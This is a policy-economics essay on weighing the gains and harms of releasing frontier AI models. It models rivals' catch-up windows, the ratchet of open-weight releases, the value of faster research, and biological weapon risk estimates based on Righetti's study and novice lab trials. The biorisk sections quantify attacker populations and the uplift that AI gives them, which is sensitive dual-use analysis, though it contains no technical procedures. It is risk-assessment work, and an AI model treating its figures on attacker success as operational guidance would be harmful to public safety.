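Suppose a release brings gains of $50 billion a year and expected harm of $100 billion a year. If nobody else would ever release an equivalent, society loses $50 billion every year. At a discount rate of 2%, that permanent loss is worth about $2.5 trillion today. But if an equivalent would have appeared in eight months anyway, the two worlds are the same from then on, and the release changes only the first eight months:

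ΔW = T × (G − H) = 8/12 × ($50 billion − $100 billion) ≈ −$33 billion

T is the length of the window in years, and G and H are the yearly gains and expected harm. The loss is $33 billion, about 75 times smaller than if it were permanent. It is still a loss because a shorter window reduces the gains and the harm in the same proportion. An analyst who only wants to know whether the release does more good than harm can therefore leave the window out, but it matters for deciding how much to spend on preventing the release. Spending $40 billion to stop it would make sense if the loss were permanent, but not for a loss of $33 billion.

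An immediate release can go from beneficial to harmful if people would use a delay to prepare. A release with annual gains of $120 billion and expected annual harm of $100 billion is worth about $13 billion over eight months. If defenders with early access could use those months to fix flaws and reduce later harm by a total of $20 billion, releasing the model immediately would leave society about $7 billion worse off than waiting. Anthropic is pursuing this kind of benefit by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software before attackers have anything similar. A release can also produce useful knowledge. Releasing the model in the first example would be worthwhile if outside researchers learned enough from it to reduce later harm by more than $33 billion.

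The sign of the net effect can also change if attackers and legitimate users would wait different lengths of time for an equivalent model. In the first example, suppose that attackers would get one in two months, perhaps by stealing it, while everyone else would wait eight. Releasing the model then brings eight months of gains, worth $33 billion, but only two months of added harm, or $17 billion. Commey derives a general version of this result. Controlled access is better when adversaries catch up slowly, but above some threshold speed it mainly delays defenders, and broad release is better. There is no threshold if misuse by opportunists is severe enough to make control better at any speed, or if the benefits of access are large enough to make release better at any speed.

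Commey's formula also gives the share of adversaries' harm that control prevents, d/(λ + d), where d is the discount rate and λ is the speed at which adversaries catch up. At Commey's discount rate of 35%, that share is 64% if adversaries take five years on average to catch up, and 19% if they take eight months.

When the window is uncertain, the calculation has to use its average length, which may be much longer than the most likely length. If there is a 90% chance that an equivalent appears in eight months and a 10% chance that none appears for ten years, the average is just over 19 months. The expected loss in the first example is then $80 billion instead of $33 billion.

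### How long the window is now

The most direct evidence is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index and when the weights of an open model that matched it became public. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published on 4 November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon Ergo, published on 1 December. Kimi leads all open-weight models on this index, and Ergo leads the American ones. Earlier gaps were similar, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

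Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more reliable, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen.

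In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The table applies these time frames to the example in which a release costs society $50 billion a year.

| Evidence | Window | Net loss from the release |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | $9 billion |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | $17 billion |
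| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | $25–29 billion |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | $33–42 billion |
| Anthropic's forecast for rivals | 6–12 months | $25–50 billion |

To estimate how far open models are behind on a dangerous capability, a test of that capability is more useful than a general score. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general score of Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, five months after Anthropic's forecast, but that does not mean it is as good at hacking or biology. General scores may also miss the abilities that matter most. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with some requests going to a fallback model. Such a score doesn't reflect abilities that a filter blocks, so open models may be further behind on those abilities than the index suggests.

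These gaps are also measured from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public access itself helps rivals catch up through *distillation*, in which a developer puts many prompts to one model and trains another on its responses. This transfers some of the first model's ability. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers make up for US limits on their access to advanced chips. They also smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad, build their own chips and engage in industrial espionage.

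A developer can therefore shorten the window by offering a model to customers, even if it keeps the weights secret. The measured gaps are a reasonable guide for a developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing its weights, but they probably understate how long a capability would stay rare if the developer let no outsiders use the model. If the developer has already hosted the model for three months and open models trail by four months, publishing the weights brings the capability forward by only one month. In the example, that costs about $4 billion.

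### When each release adds little

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for more safety testing. Petropoulos and colleagues describe how the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the result. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than existing open or closed models, and published the weights in August.

Epoch AI's general capability scores are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, although they do not measure danger. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8, below two open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek-R1 (142.2) and Qwen3-235B (145.8).

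Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target", using its own internal standards and without outside oversight. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of developers can each truthfully report a small added risk while the total grows large. This is the ratchet problem. The same Epoch AI data show how it could happen:

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Increase |
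|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Epoch's uncertainty range for each model overlaps the previous model's range. A tester who compared only consecutive models could easily have reported no clear difference each time. But Kimi K2.6's range lies entirely above DeepSeek-R1's, and the total increase of 9.4 points is larger than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

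If the gains from each small step exceed the harm it adds, the total gains exceed the total harm. The ratchet is a problem when developers look only at added risk. Suppose each developer will release any model that adds no more than $10 billion a year to expected harm. After ten releases, expected harm may be $100 billion a year higher, even though every developer has kept to its limit, and nobody has checked whether the gains exceed the harm.

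The usual reply to the critics is that a developer changes nothing by refusing alone. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Holding back gpt-oss would probably have delayed open models of that capability by a few weeks at most. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly point out in *Beyond the Binary* that, without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

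Critics and defenders of such releases can both be right, because developers face the prisoner's dilemma that Jones described. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, either of which would bring gains of $50 billion and expected harm of $100 billion a year. Each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing if the other releases, so both release, and society is $50 billion a year worse off than if both had refused. A single developer's counterfactual includes whatever its rivals will do, but a government that can bind both developers should compare their releases with a world in which neither model comes out.

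No government can bind every developer, however. The leading open-weight models on Raschka's index and Epoch's cybersecurity measure are both Chinese. A ban on open weights by the United States alone this autumn would probably not have changed the best freely available model on either measure.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose shared standards that set conditions for open release at each level of capability. An analyst can also guard against the ratchet by reporting two figures, the risk that a release adds to today's models and the total added since a fixed date. The first is the right figure for deciding on a single release, and governments can use the second to estimate how much risk a joint limit could have prevented. If one developer ignores a fixed limit and publishes a model above it, those who still comply withhold useful models from the public while preventing very little harm.

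## Valuing the innovations that wider access brings

The public's loss when a developer withholds a model depends on what people would have done with it. Many would have used it for everyday tasks or to get more done at work, and a few might have made a discovery that benefits millions. Economists can put a value on each of these, but they built their methods for whole technologies, and a restriction usually takes away far less. The analyst needs the value of the restricted increment, which is the difference between what people could do with the capability and what they can do with the best tool they still have.

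### What users would want for giving up AI

Most people pay little or nothing for AI chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of how much they value them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each amount, and the area under the curve is the average sum users would need. In March 2026, with 1,908 usable responses, it was $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. This is already net of subscription fees, because people who give up a tool also stop paying for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts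 the total at $183 billion for July 2026, by which time there were more users but the value per user had fallen slightly.

Half the users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, but 12% refused even $500. The calculation caps each person's value at $500, and with that cap, this 12% accounts for roughly half of the average. If they had all required $1,000, the average would rise by $60 and the yearly total to about $255 billion. The answers may also differ from what people would do if real money were involved, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge.

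The survey's offer covered every AI tool at once, which is a bigger difficulty for a decision about unlocking. Someone who wants $100 to give up all chatbots might want only $2 to give up the best one and keep the rest. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. An analyst could repeat the survey with a narrower offer, for example by asking drug developers what they would pay each month for a model that answers toxicology questions, given the models they already have.

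### Productivity at work

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Daron Acemoglu expects a productivity gain of less than 0.66% over ten years, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States, 0.66% is about $200 billion a year and 1.5% is $450 billion. Acemoglu's estimate may already look too low. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, that national statistics had begun to show signs of a gain.

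Acemoglu's method is the more useful of the two here because an analyst can scale it down. It starts from the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do and the saving on each. For a single capability, the analyst lists only the tasks that the capability makes possible or faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrower biology filter saves 50,000 researchers half an hour a week compared with the fallback model. Over 48 working weeks, at $80 an hour, the time saved is worth $96 million a year.

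The analyst can't simply add this kind of figure to consumer surplus. Nearly half the people in the March survey used AI for work, and some of them probably wanted more compensation because the tools help them earn more.

### What research returns to everyone else

If researchers put the time they save back into research, the benefit may be much larger than their wages, since other people use what they discover. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate this wider return for the US economy. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Charles Jones.) They imagine that the country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit per dollar of research is

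ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate, and x / y is research spending as a share of the economy. Growth has averaged 1.8%. At a discount rate of 5%, being 1.8% poorer in every future year is equivalent to losing 36% of one year's output today. Research costs 2.7% of output, so each dollar brings back about $13.30.

This method counts failed projects as well as successful ones, and it cancels out cases where one firm merely takes another's customers. But it credits research with all growth in income per person, and assumes that the gains arrive at once. Jones and Summers test such assumptions one at a time:

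| Change to the calculation | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Gains arrive 10 years later | $8.10 |
| Gains arrive 20 years later | $4.90 |
| Costs include private investment in new equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Official inflation figures are 1.1 points a year too high | $21.50 |
| Benefits include longer lives, on a low estimate | $15.80 |

Their conservative overall estimate is about $5, and they think reasonable allowances for health or inflation could raise it to $10 or $20. The discount rate matters as much as any of these changes, since the baseline return is $33.30 at 2% and $9.50 at 7%. An analyst therefore has to use the same rate for the benefits of unlocking as for the harm.

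At a return of $5 per dollar, the biologists' $96 million of saved time becomes $480 million. The $480 million replaces the $96 million rather than adding to it, because the return already includes what the research is worth to those who pay for it. This estimate assumes that biologists have the equipment and materials to make each saved hour as productive as an hour of newly funded research.

Jones and Summers calculated the average return on all research, whereas unlocking adds a little research to what is already being done. They expect extra projects to return about as much as existing ones, partly because investors are poor at telling good projects from bad in advance. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for startups were almost unrelated to later returns. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving adapted the method to estimate the return on additional research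 spending. It concluded that some work to speed up innovation would be worth funding, but remained fairly sceptical that this should be society's main priority.

### Why a few discoveries carry most of the value

The value of a discovery is roughly the number of people who use it, times how much each gains, times how long it lasts before something better replaces it. A discovery that is ten times better in all three is worth a thousand times as much. Most projects produce little or nothing, but some lead to discoveries that make others possible. Jones and Summers mention research on bacteria that live in extreme conditions in Yellowstone National Park, which led to the gene-copying methods behind the biotechnology industry.

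Researchers often describe the value of discoveries with a power law, in which the share of discoveries worth more than v falls in proportion to v^−α. When α is above 1, the most valuable 1% of discoveries account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the total value, which is 10% if α is 2 and 46% if α is 1.2. When α is 1 or less, the average value is infinite, and the average in real data tends to keep rising as more discoveries are recorded.

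Suppose, for example, that access to a capability yields $1 billion of small improvements every year, plus a 2% yearly chance of a discovery worth $100 billion. The true average is $3 billion a year. An analyst who averages a ten-year record has an 82% chance of seeing no large discovery and reporting $1 billion a year. If one does appear, the analyst reports $11 billion. No ten-year record gives the right average, and most give one that is too low. For models that have been in use for only a few months, the record of discoveries is nearly useless for estimating the average.

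An analyst who starts from a famous success can make the opposite error. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Treating it as the typical result of giving scientists a new AI tool would overstate the value of wider access, because the analyst chose the example for its large discovery.

### Discoveries nobody can name in advance

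A *windfall innovation* is an unplanned, unusually valuable discovery that wider access makes possible. Leaving windfalls out of the calculation values them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. But a developer could justify any release by assuming a large enough windfall.

The analyst can base the guess on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. This means listing research tools that became widely available and counting how many led to a major unplanned discovery within, say, ten years. If one tool in 40 brought a discovery forward, and the earlier arrival was worth $200 billion, the allowance is $5 billion per tool. The list has to include tools that led to no such discovery, and these are hard to find. Jones and Summers point out that case studies of failed innovations are rare although failure is common. The result also depends on which tools the analyst considers similar,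 so the analyst should choose them before looking at the outcomes.

A second way to value these innovations is to use the historical return to research. Estimates of $5 or $13 per dollar are based on past economic growth, which already includes the gains from unforeseen discoveries in the proportion in which they occurred. An analyst who applies such a return and then adds a separate term for these windfalls counts them twice. A higher return would be reasonable if the capability seemed more likely than ordinary research to produce windfalls, but the analyst would need to justify that separately.

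Expert forecasts are the third source, and the most recent one shows their limits. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed scientists in an OpenAI programme and found that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 250 scientists were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Of these, 72% thought AI would bring it at least three years sooner, and 21.6% thought seven to ten years. But everyone surveyed had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then volunteered to answer questions about AI. They were also comparing AI with no AI. For a release decision, forecasters would have to estimate a discovery's date both with the restricted capability and with today's public models.

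Whatever allowance the analyst makes for unforeseen discoveries, unforeseen misuse deserves one too. Counting only the surprises on one side would tilt the result.

### What it is worth to have a discovery sooner

Someone would eventually make most discoveries without wider access, so access mainly changes when they arrive. Suppose a drug saves 5,000 lives a year and access to the model helps it reach patients one year sooner. At $10 million a life, the gain is $50 billion. After that year, patients would have had the drug anyway, so there is no further gain. Access may deserve only part of the credit for the earlier arrival, since scientists, funders and trial staff also contributed. If a tenth of the credit goes to access, its share is $5 billion, the same as if access alone had brought the drug forward by about five weeks.

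Crediting access with all the lives the drug will ever save is correct only if nobody would ever have found the drug, or an equally good one, without access. Over 20 years, the drug would save 100,000 lives, worth $1 trillion before discounting. Even a tenth of that would be $100 billion, twenty times the right figure.

The $5 billion also needs to be reduced for delay and the risk of failure. If the drug is ten years away, the gain is worth $4.1 billion today at a discount rate of 2%, or $2.5 billion at 7%. If the drug is still a candidate with a one-in-ten chance of reaching patients, the expected gain is a tenth of that.

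The time before others release an equivalent model also limits the benefit. If researchers will have an equivalent in eight months anyway, they can start the same work then, so unlocking the capability now brings the drug forward by about eight months at most. In this example, that is worth $33 billion before anyone divides the credit. A developer who expects rivals to catch up in eight months therefore can't credit its release with bringing the drug forward by three years.

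### Where faster research gets stuck

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *AI in Science* that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of the 637 scientists surveyed, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, so the survey could overestimate the average time saved by scientists as a whole.

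Physical work limits how much AI can increase research output. If physical work takes up 40% of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes 40% as long as before, so a laboratory can finish at most 2.5 times as many. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, and the company combined its findings with an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results. With all non-physical work automated and research budgets unchanged, output in the model rises 15 to 16 times in some fields but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. With the AI of late 2026 and universal adoption, the model's estimates are 1.96 times for computing and 1.41 times for chemistry. The model largely leaves out the cost of equipment and materials.

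Unlocking one capability usually speeds up one stage of developing an innovation. If designing a molecule takes six months of a ten-year path to a drug, a model that does it instantly saves at most six months. It may save nothing if the laboratory already has more designs than it can test. Better designs are then worth more than extra ones, because the laboratory has to test fewer to find one that works.

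Recent work on protein design gives some support for this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude models designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. Raising the success rate from 12.5% to 28% cuts the average number of designs a laboratory tests for each success from eight to fewer than four.

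Anthropic used both Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use, and Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, so these figures do not show what wider access to a restricted model would add. If Opus 4.8 could have produced most of the successes alone, wider access to Mythos would have added little to them. The analyst would need separate success rates for the two models on the same targets.

A protein that attaches to its target is also far from being a medicine, because a company still has to turn it into a drug and test that drug in patients. A better model might help the company choose a drug that is less likely to fail, but it cannot shorten the time it takes to see whether patients improve.

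### The June 2026 shutdown as a test

The US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone at once on 12 June 2026, for reasons unrelated to how useful the models were to their users. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because they can study its effects much as if they had run the experiment themselves. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

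Anthropic's records would show how many Fable users switched to an older Claude model, how many stopped working on a task, and how much longer the rest took. An analyst could compare them with customers who had used only the older models all along. If the first group's completed work fell by 6% and the second group's by 1%, the estimated effect would be a loss of five percentage points. A similar comparison could be made with public software projects, without the company's data. Some organisations also got Mythos 5 back a few days before the order ended, so they could be compared with those still without it. But the government did not choose them at random, and because they run critical infrastructure, their gains would mostly be in security.

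The consumer surveys give a rough ceiling for the loss to individual users in the United States. If AI tools are worth $183 billion a year to these users, losing all of them for 18 days would cost about $9 billion. In the March survey, 18.7% of respondents used Claude, which lowers the figure to $1.7 billion. But Claude users still had other AI tools. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that Opus 4.8 stayed online, and competing models such as GPT-5.5 were also available. If Fable's added value was a tenth of what users get from AI altogether, which is only a guess, they lost about $170 million. This estimate excludes businesses and users in other countries.

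The shutdown was so short that it is a poor guide to the effects of a lasting restriction. Some users would have postponed work until July, so the drop in June would overstate what they lost. Others had barely started using the new models and had not yet built anything around them, so the drop would understate the loss from a lasting restriction. An 18-day delay in research would be almost impossible to detect, because many other things determine when a scientist publishes a paper or a company starts a trial. The Stanford surveys don't isolate the shutdown's effect either, because the slight fall in value per user between March and July covers all AI tools and could have many causes.

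The shutdown would provide even less evidence about the value of the most dangerous capabilities. In June, Fable 5 still blocked almost all biology questions, so biologists lost little more when it went offline. Neither Kahn nor Engadget estimates what users lost. A developer could learn more by giving vetted laboratories access to a restricted model in random order and comparing those with access to those still waiting. But a year's comparison would measure the time saved on ordinary work and would probably miss the rare discovery that matters most.

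## From capability tests to expected deaths in biology

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They ask a model virology questions, have people draft plans with and without its help, or watch novices attempt laboratory work. Each test produces a score, which an analyst has to convert into expected deaths per year to weigh the danger against the gains in the net welfare formula.

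A model can score very well on capability tests and still add little danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment. A few months later, novices in a laboratory trial did no better with AI than with the internet alone. Even if AI had helped them, the harm would have depended on factors that tests of a model don't measure: how many people want to start an epidemic, whether anyone stops them, and whether the virus spreads.

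### Six factors in a lone attack

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study from the AI governance non-profit GovAI, estimates the missing quantities for one kind of attack. In this attack, one person or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus that causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimates leave out state programmes, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so they cover only part of the biological risk.

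The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as screening by suppliers and detection by the police.
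- R is the share who would try in a given year, meaning that they put in at least a month of effort.
- E is the chance that a released virus goes on to cause an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated A from US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world, and D from the history of natural epidemics. The other four estimates are based mostly on interviews, expert surveys and comparisons with other crimes.

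Two test results then change the inputs. In a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) graduates who can make a virus within three months. In a planning exercise, graduates with AI write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in an earlier study. The table shows the inputs before and after a model passes both tests.

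| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

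The last row is the product of the four above it. The study's detailed tables make clear that O is the share of people who would succeed, although its summary tables label it as the share who would be caught. AI improves the plans, but the additional people who could now make a virus would be less exceptional than those who can do it today. Righetti assumes that these two effects roughly cancel, so O stays the same.

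Adding up the last row gives about 8 successful releases per 1,000 years without AI help and 57 with it. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.14%. The study's simulations, which draw every input at random from its range, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

L depends heavily on persistence. Righetti estimates that, of the people who would put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Forecasters thought that a STEM graduate had a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. A model that helped only the most patient people would therefore change little. To have a large effect, a model would have to enable novices to succeed within three to six months, when more of them would still be trying.

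### What the model predicts

With both tests passed and no safeguards in place, Righetti's main results are:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1.0% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The additional 12,000 deaths come to about $100 billion a year at $8.75 million per life, or $170 billion at the official $14.2 million. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would rise to about 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti then assumes that an average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

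Much of the uncertainty, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, is common to both columns, so the overlap between the 90% ranges does not make the rise doubtful. If fewer people want to do this than Righetti thinks, both figures are too high.

Only about a third of the rise comes from the STEM graduates' success rate, which the laboratory trial would measure. Raising that rate from 1% to 11%, and changing nothing else, takes the yearly chance from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that a model this good would also double the success rate of PhDs, raise everyone else's tenfold, and lead twice as many people without a PhD to try, because they would think success more likely. If no more people tried than before, the yearly chance would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

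Skill and intent also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of them with intent rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Why 1.05% of 2.5 million is not 14,000

If an epidemic has a 1.05% chance of happening each year and would kill 2.5 million people on average, expected deaths should be about 26,000 a year, nearly twice the headline figure. At the baseline, multiplying the chance by the toll gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the reported figure is 2,000.

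The likely reason is that the published figures mix two kinds of average. The 14,000 is the median of the simulations, while the 2.5 million is a mean. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and the study models them with a lognormal distribution. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the mean up. Multiplying 1.05% by the median toll gives 10,500 deaths, which is much closer to 14,000.

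The difference matters because expected harm is a mean. If the simulated death tolls also follow a roughly lognormal distribution, their 90% ranges imply a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. The same inputs would then give an added harm of about 50,000 deaths a year, or $440 billion at Righetti's value per life, which is four times the headline estimate.

### The reviewers' lower figures

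Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) read a draft of the study and entered their own values. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without AI help to 0.6% with it, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 3.3% for the latter. Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The six specialists alone estimated a smaller increase, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000.

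This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own, which probably drew their answers closer. Even so, for some inputs one reviewer's whole 90% range was above another's.

### What 68 forecasters expected

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters judged the overall risk directly, without seeing Righetti's estimates. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached various capabilities.

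The median expert put the baseline annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The extra 1.2 percentage points imply at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, worth $17 billion at the official value per death. If such epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, the extra risk would imply 30,000 expected deaths a year.

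The experts also thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. But an analyst can't count all of it as the harm from unlocking a model, because DNA suppliers would still screen customers and orders after the model's safeguards were removed.

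Most participants expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. After surveying them, the researchers tested existing models and found that AI had already passed the virology threshold, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. This result doesn't imply that the risk is 1.5%, because someone who expects a model to pass a test in 2032, and is asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, may picture AI advancing much faster in every way. When a model does pass, the test may just have been easier than it looked. In a survey that began later in 2025, after o3 had passed, a different group again put the yearly risk at 0.3%.

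### A trial with novices in a laboratory

That later survey accompanied the most direct test so far of whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Participants had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and minimal instructions. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that resemble steps in rebuilding a virus.

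*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three tasks. With groups of equal size, that is five people and four. A standard 95% range for the difference runs from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better. This is evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the ten-point improvement in Righetti's scenario, though the trial had different tasks and a shorter time limit. But the result doesn't rule out that AI doubled their chance of success. Active Site's analysis of individual tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

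Before they knew the result, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted it.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

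Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents gave new forecasts of the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Most respondents had been badly wrong about how much AI would help, but they changed their risk estimates only a little. Either they thought novices accounted for little of the risk, or they expected later models to help more.

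The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate was 0.7%, a little over twice the 0.3% baseline. Righetti gets a sevenfold rise from a smaller improvement in skill. Part of the gap is probably due to accidents, which the forecasters counted and Righetti did not. If accidents make up 0.2 percentage points of the baseline and AI leaves them unchanged, the risk of a deliberate outbreak rises fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is much closer to Righetti's result.

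The models in the trial are now about eighteen months old. Forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but earlier forecasts of AI's progress in virology were years too slow. The trial also included no trained biologists, who account for about three quarters of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. Doubling their success rate alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.28%.

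Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, covers people of this kind. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written tasks with AI, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Neither these scores nor the company's later judgement about Fable 5 shows how many more biologists would succeed in the lab with AI.

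### Where the estimates differ

The published estimates look further apart than they are because deaths are counted differently in each. The last column uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic for every estimate.

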